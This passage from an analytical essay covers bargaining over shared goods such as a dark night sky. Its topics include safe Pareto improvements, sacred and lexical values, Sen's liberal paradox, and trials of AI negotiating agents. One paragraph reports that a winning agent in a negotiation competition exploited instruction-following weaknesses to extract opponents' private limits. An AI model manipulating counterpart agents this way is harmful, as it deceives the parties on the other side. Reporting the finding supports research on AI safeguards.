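This works only if the delegate gives in as readily to the threat of the billboard as to the threat of the satellites. If A suspects that the delegate will ignore the billboard, it will go back to threatening the sky. B must also not refuse more often just because refusal has become safe, since A would then have no reason to go along with the change.

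Another kind lets the parties renegotiate after their demands have clashed. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents bargain over the values of a future AI. One demands half of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if its demand isn't met. Under renegotiation they keep the same demands, but if the talks fail, they compete for control without the device.

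They could, however, get stuck arguing over which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) addresses this with programs that read each other, like those that funded parks for the Democrat and the Republican. Each party's program bargains as it would have without a fallback. If the demands clash, it offers to fall back on outcomes that are better for both sides than the conflict, but no better for the other side than if that side had given in completely. Because of this limit, the other side can't profit by making an extreme demand and waiting for the fallback.

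Their main result is that, under certain conditions, each party expects to do best by using such a program, and no party ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. Suppose two groups are dividing 100, and a failed negotiation leads to a conflict that leaves each with −50. A group that conceded everything would get 0, so with the program each is sure of at least 0. If both insist on 60, they might both end up with 0, perhaps by leaving the disputed resource unused. This avoids the conflict but still wastes the whole 100.

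The conditions are demanding. Each party must know how much the other values each possible outcome, and must be able to read the other's program and check how it would have responded to different programs. The proof also assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, with neither announcing its choice first. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that unpublished work suggests the argument does not need this assumption, but the Center has not yet checked this precisely.

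Each party must also expect that the other won't respond to its offer of a fallback by bargaining harder. This is plausible if the offer lapses whenever the other party bargains harder. But in the published version, one of the programs makes the offer unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is probably easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it.

People could also rule out these methods by accident. As a precaution, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. The AI then could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AI systems had left no human to ask. Surrogate goals may also work only if the parties adopt them before making other commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to test whether current AI systems recommend commitments that would rule out these methods. In its experience so far, these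 systems have mostly been poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

Even a perfect safe Pareto improvement of these kinds would leave bargaining power unchanged. That is much of its appeal, because a party with strong threats loses nothing by accepting it. It also means the group with 1 per cent of the world's resources could still end up with half. B's delegate can keep the stars visible even when the talks fail, but B still pays 45 each time its delegate gives in.

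## Values that cannot be traded

Every price in the night-sky case, including the 45 that A extorts, depends on B being able to say what the stars are worth to it. B might refuse to name a figure, perhaps because it thinks that nobody should buy or sell the stars, or that a dark sky matters more than anything money could buy.

### Four kinds of refusal

People can mean several things when they say that something isn't for sale, and each meaning rules out different deals.

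B may hold a sacred value, one that its holder refuses to exchange for money or other material goods. According to *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), a moral community treats such a value as infinitely important and considers it wrong even to compare it with ordinary goods. But the refusal depends on what the other side offers. B might turn down any sum of money, yet accept a few satellites if A gave up something A holds sacred.

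B may instead give the dark sky lexical priority, which means ranking any improvement in it above any amount of anything else. B then won't accept anything, sacred or not, in return for a worse sky, but will give up anything else for a better one. If environmentalists rank the Earth above everything and utilitarians rank the distant galaxies above everything, they are ideal trading partners, because each will give up what the other wants most.

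Other people have a rule against doing something themselves, whatever the consequences, which philosophers call a side constraint. Suppose a pacifist group has a rule against making bombs, and a neighbour offers to destroy ten of its own if the pacifists build one for it. A group that wanted as few bombs as possible would accept, since there would be nine fewer. The pacifists refuse, but they might pay the neighbour to destroy the ten. Ord points out that side constraints rule out only trades in which someone would break their own rule, and that none of his examples of moral trade requires this. Someone who must never lie might even think it permissible to persuade another person to lie to prevent suffering.

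Finally, two groups may make demands that no single outcome can meet. For example, two religions might each require that the same hilltop hold only their own temple. If one of them would accept compensation, this is much like the night-sky case. If neither will, there may be no outcome that both prefer to the threat point. (Groups with linear values and rival aims can at least divide their resources.) But if fighting could ruin the hilltop, both sides would do better to draw lots for it, as long as the loser accepts the result.

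| Reason for refusing | Premise of the reply that fails | Deals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred value | The sixth (everything at stake can be exchanged), when the offer is material | Exchanges of one sacred value for another, and symbolic concessions |
| Lexical priority | The sixth, for anything that makes the top value worse or less certain | Deals that protect the top value or leave it alone |
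| Rule against one's own act | The sixth, for that act | Deals in which the person does something else |
| Demands that no outcome can meet, without compensation | The second (an outcome better for all exists), and the sixth | Settlements that avoid damage to what both sides want |

### Why lexical priority breaks Nash's formula

Let p be the chance of a dark sky and m the money B has. If B gives the sky lexical priority, it always prefers the option with the higher p, and compares m only when p is the same. No payment can therefore compensate B for even a tiny risk to the dark sky. B prefers a certain dark sky and no money to a 99.9 per cent chance of one and any amount of money.

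Nash's formula needs a single number for how good each option is to B. Suppose such numbers existed, with a higher number for every option that B prefers. This leads to a contradiction:

1. For any given p, B prefers having 1 unit of money to having none. The number for (p, 1) is therefore higher than the number for (p, 0), and there is a gap between them.
2. If one chance of a dark sky is higher than another, B prefers the higher chance with no money to the lower chance with 1 unit. The gap for the higher chance therefore lies entirely above the gap for the lower one, so no two gaps overlap.
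3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Each possible value of p would therefore have a fraction of its own.
4. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in one endless list, but no such list can contain every number between 0 and 1. There are too many values of p for each to have its own fraction.

So no single number can represent B's preferences, and the formula has no value for B to multiply. Both sides may still agree that one option is better than another. Ord notes that some moral theories rank options in ways that numbers can't exactly represent, but his basic account of moral trade needs only comparisons between options. Without a number for B, the two sides can't use Nash's method to choose among the deals they would both accept.

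We can get some idea of how such a B would fare by giving the dark sky ever higher finite values. The satellites are worth 60 to A, who may launch them freely.

| Value of a dark sky to B | If B can pay up to 300 | If B can pay up to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pays 80 for a dark sky | Pays 50 for a 67% chance |
| 200 | Pays 130 for a dark sky | Pays 50 for a 54% chance |
| 1,000 | Pays 300 for a dark sky | Pays 50 for a 44% chance |
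| 1,000,000 | Pays 300 for a dark sky | Pays 50 for a 42% chance |

B gets worse terms the more it cares. A richer B pays everything it has, and a poorer B gets a smaller chance for the same money. If launches need B's consent, B keeps its dark sky and its money in every row, so the starting rights matter even more to a group with lexical values.

A group can refuse every payment without having lexical values. Suppose losing the stars would lower B's well-being by 5 units, and no amount of money could raise it by more than 4. B would turn down any sum for the stars. But it would accept a 1 per cent risk of losing them, which lowers its expected well-being by 0.05, in return for enough money to raise it by 0.1. Nash's formula works for this B. To find out whether B's values are lexical, one would have to offer it money to accept a small risk to the stars, as well as large sums to give them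 up.

I suspect few groups would pass that test, since a group with lexical values could never spend anything on comfort if the money could make the sky even slightly safer. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that people who call a value infinitely important may not act as if it is.

### How people react to taboo trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues call an exchange of a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. In their first experiment, run between 1991 and 1994, 127 students from campus political groups in the United States judged routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and illegal ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On an index built from seven-point scales, moral outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones.

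The reaction depended heavily on ideology. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were all angry about the taboo purchases, but libertarians hardly minded them. Socialists disliked even the routine purchases more than the other groups did. One group's ordinary offer may therefore be an insult to another. (There were only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, so the exact differences between the groups are uncertain.)

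A second experiment, with 228 participants, showed that people may object when someone merely considers such an offer. Participants read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In some versions, saving him would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In others, the director had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Tetlock and colleagues call such a choice, between two sacred values, a tragic trade-off.

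| Average outrage at the director | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: Johnny or the money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic: Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People wanted the director to think hard about which child to save, but not about whether a child was worth $1 million. Even when he chose Johnny over the money, their outrage averaged 3.43 if he had thought for a long time and 1.51 if he had decided at once.

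This is a problem for bargaining procedures that begin by asking for a price. In Krier's bargaining club, for instance, homeowners each enter the lowest payment they would accept. Someone who regards their home as sacred might take offence at the question and think less of neighbours who answered it carefully. This would also affect the third premise, because the parties can't find a good deal if asking about one ends the negotiation.

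### Money and symbols in the Israeli–Palestinian dispute

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with people who had more at stake than students judging an imaginary hospital, because a real peace deal would change their lives. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the Palestinian students identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

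Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises. Ginges and colleagues counted people as "moral absolutists" if they also rejected any trade-off, however much it would benefit their people. The absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers on giving up land, 54 per cent of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees on the right of return. The rest were strongly opposed but didn't rule out a compromise in extreme circumstances.

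Participants in each experiment read one of three versions of a hypothetical deal, chosen at random. These are the versions from one of the settler experiments:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees, and there are two states |
| Added money | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| Added symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them |

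Adding money made the non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The pattern was similar in all three populations. It also appeared when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, so the absolutists weren't only objecting to cash.

Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' opposition. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by nearly half. If one student in five would have reacted this way to the basic deal, a drop of that size would leave about one in nine. Among the settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters. Among the refugees, the odds of reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack fell by nearly half. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so it's less likely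 that people accepted the concessions for practical reasons.

These effects are large, but they concern feelings about hypothetical deals. Each of the three versions also went to only about 90 absolutist settlers. The concessions had a weaker effect on settlers' average support for violence than on intense support, and the p-value for average support was about 0.06 even on a one-tailed test, which can detect a change in only one direction. The article reports the effect of money mainly through charts and significance tests, so it is clearer that money raised opposition than by how much.

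Even a large, secure share of resources may not help a group much in a dispute over sacred values. If B held the right to a dark sky and regarded it as sacred, A might get further by publicly acknowledging that right than by doubling its offer. A group may also need something of its own to give up that the other side recognises as a real loss. Ord suggests that a virtual currency exchangeable only for moral services might help reduce people's unease about trading sacred values for ordinary ones.

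### Later studies, and changing the question

Values can become sacred fairly quickly. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) studied attitudes to Iran's nuclear programme, which was much newer than most disputes over land or religion. Some Iranians already treated the programme as sacred, and they disapproved more strongly of deals that offered money to end it. But the study had only 75 participants and didn't clearly separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

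A larger survey in 2010 covered 2,000 Iranians, mostly young male graduates. About 1,400 of them were asked to consider giving up the nuclear energy programme in return for compensation, under threat of sanctions, or without outside pressure. *‘Sacred values’ and the development of nuclear weapons*, the researchers' article in Al Jazeera, reports that incentives and sanctions backfired for about 14 per cent of this group. Whether such a small minority can block a deal depends on who they are and whether the deal needs their consent.

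Atran reports similar findings from Indonesia, India and Afghanistan in an article for the Library of Social Science (2016). *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review from his research programme, still warns that trying to buy off devoted opponents could well backfire. These studies come from overlapping groups of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same results from independent teams would be. However, Atran and Axelrod point out in *Reframing Sacred Values* that the Israeli and Palestinian work has the advantage of using random samples of the people in the dispute, whereas much earlier research relied on American college students who chose to take part.

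*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. In the hospital case, the director could say that the $1 million would buy equipment to save three other patients. Many people might then see a choice between lives rather than between a boy and money, even if the hospital had already planned to buy that equipment.

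About 90 per cent of people in surveys oppose markets in organs and adoption, according to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. Some of this opposition may rest on beliefs about consequences, and people can revise those beliefs. Someone who opposes organ sales because the poor would suffer might accept a scheme that protected the poor, but someone who thinks selling organs is wrong in itself would not.

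*Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found partial support in Israel for the idea that information about losses can change attitudes. For example, a concrete future threat to democracy could change the views of non-religious Israelis. This fits Tetlock's account, because a threat to democracy makes people weigh one important value against another.

On the present evidence, most professed sacred values rule out some kinds of offer but not every deal. Ginges and colleagues note that some researchers concluded from laboratory studies that such values are only "pseudosacred". Their own participants cared far more about the issues than those in the laboratory studies, and offers of money made them less willing to compromise. But Ginges and colleagues also think that people can rank sacred values against one another, so a sacred value needn't have infinite weight.

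### Prude, Lewd and one book

Some demands are hard to satisfy because they concern how other people live. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that such demands can bring two attractive principles into conflict. One is that each person should decide at least some private matters alone, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly. The other is the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

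Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that Prude considers indecent.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

*Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains the rankings by what each man wants. Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book himself. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but thinks it less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

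Prude would rather leave the book unread than read it himself, and that choice is his own business, so "nobody reads it" should beat "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so by the same principle "Lewd reads it" should beat "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle favours "Prude reads it". Econlib describes this as a cycle. Each of the three outcomes loses to another, so a society that follows both principles has no best choice.

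If each man exercises his rights, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. Secure control over one's own life can thus produce an inefficient outcome even when there are no satellites, floods or threats. A's habits on its own land become part of a shared outcome once B cares about them, because B has to live in a world with them.

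### Can they contract out of it?

One reply is that Prude and Lewd should make a deal. Prude promises to read the novel, Lewd promises not to, and both are happier than if each had chosen alone. Each keeps his rights and chooses to use them in an exchange. The reply treats their case as a small version of groups buying shared outcomes.

Money gives the two men more options. Suppose that, compared with nobody reading the book, Prude loses 20 if he reads it and 50 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 15 if Prude reads it and 10 if he reads it himself. These numbers fit the rankings in the table. Together, the men lose 5 if Prude reads the book and 40 if Lewd does, so if Prude can pay, the best deal is for nobody to read it. Under Nash's solution, Prude would pay Lewd 30, and each would be better off by 20 than if Lewd read the book.

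One objection to these contracts is that they are hard to enforce. Prude would still rather not read the book after promising to, so once Lewd has given it up, Prude can leave it unread and claim to have finished it. To check, somebody would have to watch him read or test him on the plot. A state that enforced many such promises would have to supervise the parts of life that the liberal principle was supposed to protect. The fifth premise, that the agreement will hold, is therefore in tension with privacy.

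A second objection is that people with liberal values may not want the contract. Lewd might enjoy the thought of Prude reading the book and still think it wrong to bargain over what Prude reads. The two men would then be choosing to stay at an outcome they both like less, and it isn't clear that anyone should correct this.

It is also unclear when such a contract is voluntary. Economists commonly hold that governments shouldn't stop adults from making voluntary agreements that harm nobody else. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, argues that this principle is ambiguous, partly because it depends on what "voluntary" means. Prude agrees to read a book he dislikes, but only so that Lewd won't read it. Lewd isn't extorting him, since Lewd wants to read it anyway. But if Lewd were only pretending to want to read it, the same contract would be much closer to extortion.

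The principle also assumes that the deal affects nobody else, which is hard to guarantee when people have preferences about how others live. A thousand neighbours might object to the deal between Prude and Lewd and want a say in it. Or suppose they would each pay 1 to stop a family from practising its religion, and the practice is worth 600 to the family. A payment of 800 would leave everyone better off by their own standards. Many liberals would still dislike a society in which large or rich groups could buy conformity from small or poor ones, especially if the family needed the money. Free riding might prevent the purchase, in which case a failure of bargaining would help to protect a minority.

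Philosophers have also tried to escape the paradox by applying the Pareto principle to the choice of a code of rights, then letting people live as they like within it. Another attempt allowed for people who see the same act from different perspectives, but the website Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can return even then. The contract reply is probably the best answer for people who think they may waive their rights, but it offers less to those who think some rights shouldn't be for sale at all.

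### Would reflection or wealth help?

People sometimes revise sacred commitments. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, give the example of the Mormon Church, which had treated polygamy as a defining religious practice. Under intense pressure from the American government, its president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Outside pressure appears to have caused much of this change, so it is weak evidence about how much reflection alone would change such commitments.

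AI advisers might help where people disagree mainly about facts, such as whether an organ market would hurt the poor. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring people's basic values together. People who start with similar values may still be close after a little reflection but far apart after a lot. People may also accept only advice that leaves their starting beliefs intact, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. An environmentalist might then use AI to defend the environment very effectively, but never to examine whether some of it could be traded.

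Greater wealth could make refusals more common. Suppose again that losing the stars would lower B's well-being by 5 units, and that money can provide at most 10 units. If B is poor and has only 3 of those units, it could still gain 7, so a large enough payment would persuade it to give up the stars. If B is rich and already has 9, it could gain only 1 and would refuse any sum, even though it cares about the stars no more than it would if it were poor.

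A would probably be richer too. If it wanted the satellites only for their income, it might no longer care much about launching them, and the dispute could disappear. A rich world could also protect many holy places and landscapes at little cost to anyone. But as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, the wants that even very rich people can't fully satisfy may be ideological. They may also be about status. If two groups each want more giant artworks in space than the other has, no amount of wealth can satisfy both.

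### Refusal as a bargaining tactic

A group can also pretend that something is sacred to get a better price. Suppose launches need B's consent, satellites are now worth 140 to A, and B would accept as little as 100. Under Nash's solution, A would pay 120. If B convinces A that it can't accept less than 135, it may get 135. But if B convinces A that no payment is acceptable, A may make no offer, and B loses the 20 it would have gained. B therefore has to seem unwilling to sell while leaving itself a way to accept, perhaps by calling the payment a conservation fund.

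This makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. When people accept a deal after a change of wording, they may sincerely find the new form acceptable or may have been waiting for an excuse. People's responses to a higher offer are more informative. A group that is bluffing should usually be pleased to get one, whereas the absolutists surveyed by Ginges and colleagues became angrier. A higher offer could also give a group reason to hold out, since it suggests the buyer would pay more still, but that reasoning should also have appealed to the non-absolutists, whose opposition fell.

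Leaders have more reason to bluff than anonymous survey respondents do. In a 2006 interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, and that the two sides could then discuss the right of return. Isaac Ben-Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once Israelis felt it had recognised their right to exist as a Jewish state. Both may have been sincere, but both were also asking the other side to concede something before talks began.

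A leader who would personally accept money may be unable to take it. Participants in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment condemned the hospital director for taking a long time to consider a taboo trade-off, and a leader's followers might react the same way. The prospect of their anger makes the leader's refusal believable, which can win concessions from the other side. A group may therefore gain by teaching its members never to forgive a compromise, but if its rival does the same, neither leader can accept a deal that both would privately prefer.

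## Compromise brokered by AI negotiators and mediators

A leader who can't risk being seen considering an offer could let an AI system explore it instead. The system could be an AI delegate, which acts only for the leader's side, or an AI mediator, which proposes agreements among the parties without representing any of them.

Delegates mainly reduce transaction costs. If ten satellite companies and ten groups of stargazers each had a delegate, the delegates could find each other, exchange terms and draft a contract in seconds. A mediator mainly helps find terms the parties would overlook or be afraid to suggest. A and B could each tell it in confidence what the sky is worth to them, and it could propose a price without revealing either figure.

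Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits both designs, even with a perfectly trustworthy mediator. But many worthwhile deals fail today because nobody has time to arrange them.

### Krier's society of delegates

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, imagines delegates handling much of what regulation does now. His proposal has four main steps:

1. Each delegate learns what its owner wants, through conversation and experience. It might learn that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car if this added less than ten minutes to the journey.
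2. Delegates put prices on side effects. Residents could charge taxis for cutting through their street, and drop the fee to zero for a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital.
3. Delegates with similar interests form coalitions. If a factory wants to pollute more, the delegates of 10,000 residents could join together almost instantly and name a single price.
4. Delegates settle within limits that others set. The law comes first, then the terms of the company that supplies the delegate. Within those limits, the delegate serves its owner.

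All this depends on negotiation being extremely cheap. Suppose a truck's shortcut saves its operator £6 and does 2 pence of harm to each of 200 residents, or £4 in total. The surplus is £2, so negotiating at a cost of one penny per resident would use it all up. At a twentieth of a penny each, the negotiations would cost 10 pence, and the operator could compensate every resident and still gain £1.90.

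Cheap negotiation would also remove one obstacle to buying a dark sky, since the ten groups of stargazers would no longer skip the negotiations to save the cost of a negotiator. But each loyal negotiator would still try to get the other groups to pay so that its own group didn't have to.

Krier's coalitions therefore work best when their members hold the right at stake. Residents who have a right to clean air must join the deal to receive the factory's money. But if the factory has a right to pollute, the residents have to raise the money themselves, and free riding becomes a problem again, however fast their delegates can organise.

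Krier limits what AI delegates could bargain over. Existing law and democratic politics would decide who holds which right at the start. He doesn't want delegates micromanaging nuclear safety or monetary policy, and he expects some rules, such as basic property rights, to stay fixed because constant renegotiation would discourage investment. He also thinks some risks can't have a price. Someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and if a discovery let one person threaten civilisation, Krier would have the state ban its use outright.

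This last exception excludes from bargaining some of the shared outcomes people have most reason to care about. A state can impose such a ban within its borders, but no state has the authority to impose it on all the others. Krier mentions disputes between states only as something delegates might help with one day.

### Lower costs and new congestion

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues share the hope that AI agents will make deals much cheaper. They expect people to adopt the agents first where they already pay for help, such as in property sales and job searches. Someone who buys a house once a decade usually deals with professionals who handle sales every day, and an AI agent could let the buyer draw on the experience of millions of past sales.

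The agent also has to know what its owner wants. A person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the buyer may be unable to state all of these preferences, and that the agent may misunderstand the ones the buyer does state. Small errors do more damage when the agent has to combine many preferences.

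Preferences about shared outcomes are more like the buyer's. Someone who wants a stable climate may never have considered how much farmland to give up for it. A delegate would have to help its owner form a view before representing it, so even a loyal delegate would have some influence over what its owner wants.

Easy communication can also cause congestion. When job applications take almost no effort, people send far more of them, and employers find it harder to pick the right candidate. An application is also weaker evidence of the applicant's interest once it no longer takes an evening to write. A reader of Krier's essay similarly objected that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them shows what people really want.

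Suppose a thousand groups each have a delegate that sends ten proposals a day about the sky to every other delegate. Each delegate then has 9,990 proposals to assess each day, which makes nearly 10 million assessments in total. Each proposal may still be worth sending, because the sender only has to write it once and most of the work falls on the 999 delegates who have to read it.

A fee for each proposal would make senders bear more of this burden. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for access, and Shahidi and colleagues think social media platforms may charge for each post. But a fee high enough to deter a rich group from sending trivial proposals might stop a poor group from sending an important one.

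According to the chapter, AI agents can also start talks months early and conduct many at once, because they don't get tired. This should help people who now accept poor terms because they are sick of haggling. It would help less if the owner were in a hurry, as a group would be if the sea were about to flood its land.

Shahidi and colleagues also suggest a way to ask sensitive questions safely. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions. If both sides commit their agents to asking every legally permitted question, asking no longer reveals anything. The same routine might protect political leaders, because if delegates always asked the price of everything, followers couldn't take the question as a sign that their leader was thinking of selling something sacred.

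### A British programme on trust between agents

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funding body set up by the British government, is paying for some of the tools that such deals would need, through a programme that it says has nearly £50 million. ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), draws on Krier's essay and lists three requirements for AI agents to coordinate on people's behalf: they must share their users' preferences, be capable enough for the task, and be able to deal with agents that have competing goals. The programme concentrates on the third requirement and aims to make progress even with agents that are neither very capable nor fully aligned.

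An agent would work out its user's security requirements, negotiate a common policy with other agents, choose or design a secure way to carry out the agreement, and then report back in a form the user can check. One possible use is verifiable forgetting. For example, a lender could read someone's financial history and then prove that it had deleted the information. In the night-sky case, B might be more willing to discuss its valuation if it knew that A would keep no record of failed talks.

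The thesis leaves open how agents should jointly pursue what their users want, which is the question Nash's solution is meant to answer. The second version of the thesis dropped AI game theory as a core area of research and added work on security, so the programme may do more to make agreements safe than to help parties choose between them. ARIA plans to test the tools from early 2027 in an "Arena", where AI agents will run small organisations that trade with each other and sell real products.

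### Trials of AI bargaining

In trials so far, AI agents have been fairly good at making ordinary deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in which the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and the agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Participants generally thought the deals were fair, and 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. One agent, however, bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

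*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested large language models as buyers and sellers with private information in a supply chain. The models captured about 90 per cent of the possible surplus, but delays reduced its value to about 67 per cent. Models from different companies also divided the surplus differently.

The more patient side got better terms, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the effect was weaker than in the model. When the buyer had a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller had one of 0.4, the buyer received 63 or 76 per cent of the surplus, depending on the retail price. With those factors reversed, the buyer received 37 per cent at the higher retail price. In Rubinstein's model, which assumes that neither side has private information, the patient buyer would get at least 84 per cent and the impatient one at most 16 per cent.

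In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's instructions affect its results. In their competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job, in about 120,000 negotiations. In the chair sale, one side could gain only at the other's expense. The tenancy and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them, as in moral trade.

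Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often, and so earned more overall in the negotiations with several issues. But they got less from each agreement, while dominant agents got more. The best all-round agent prepared by working out its priorities, its limits and what the other side might want. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value it created and the 93rd for the value it kept.

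A negotiator who was both very warm and very dominant might get the advantages of both traits. Few people can sustain this combination, but *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can. They can also begin each negotiation in the same manner, even if the last opponent was hostile.

More troublingly, the agent that won the most for itself did so by exploiting a weakness in how language models follow instructions to make its opponents reveal their private limits. Opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of all agents, but only after they had agreed to its deals. Better safeguards might stop this particular trick. Until they do, a group could lose much of the surplus in a negotiation even if nobody touches its property.

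Larger markets cause other problems. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. Some models came close to the best possible result when given the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' total benefit, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

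The agents also tended to accept the first offer, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying fast as from offering better quality. Bansal and colleagues think the experiment's design may partly explain why longer lists did harm, and newer models may do better. But delegates choosing among thousands of plans for the sky would face a similar search. If they also favoured early offers, the group that wrote the first plan could have a large, undeserved advantage.

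### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and homes. They gave the seller's agent the item's wholesale cost and the buyer's agent a budget. To measure the effect of unequal ability, they paired DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with three weaker ones and compared the resulting prices with those in deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1.

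Anthropic made a similar comparison without telling its employees. Besides the real market, it ran three others with the same people and goods. In two of the four, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time.

| Trial | When the weaker agent sold | When the weaker agent bought |
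|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Price 7 to 14 per cent lower | Price 1 to 2 per cent higher |
| Anthropic | Price $2.68 lower | Price $2.45 higher |

The price differences Anthropic reported are substantial relative to the average price of about $20. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget about 12 per cent of the time. Other buyer agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. An earlier study, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), found that when GPT-4 played a buyer who valued an item at about ten times its production cost, it answered the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41 per cent of trials. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was treating meeting the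 seller in the middle as a requirement.

Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and a fully capable delegate would make none. But one capable delegate may still bargain better than another, and people may not notice that theirs is worse. Anthropic's employees rated deals by Haiku and Opus as almost equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's.

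Krier expects users to abandon bad delegates quickly, because switching will be very easy. Anthropic's results cast doubt on this, since people won't switch if they can't see that anything is wrong. Independent tests would help, and Shahidi and colleagues expect plenty of demand for them.

Telling a weak agent to bargain harder may not help much either. In Anthropic's trial, aggressive instructions had no clear effect on results. Instructions mattered more in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, perhaps because contestants spent days refining them, while Anthropic's employees only described their wishes in a short interview. Anthropic's trial was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

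So that poor people are also represented, Krier proposes that governments or philanthropists pay for basic delegates, or give everyone some free computing power. Everyone would then have a representative, but bargaining also depends on how good the other side's representative is. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that if more computing power makes an agent perform better, the cost of representation could rise with the stakes. They expect the benefits of extra computing power to diminish eventually. Even so, a rich group negotiating over the climate might pay a great deal for a very small advantage.

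### From snowboards to the night sky

A person who doesn't like the price of a snowboard can buy another or do without, but everyone has to share the same night sky. Consumer goods also have familiar prices. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled on average about 6 per cent below the retail price. A dark sky has no familiar price, so a better delegate might be able to win a much larger part of the surplus.

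Most deals in these trials also needed only two parties to agree. If a plan for the sky needed ten separate agreements, each with the 81 per cent success rate of Vaccaro and colleagues' best agent, it would go through only about 12 per cent of the time. (This assumes that the negotiations are independent and that nobody tries again, so it is only a rough illustration.)

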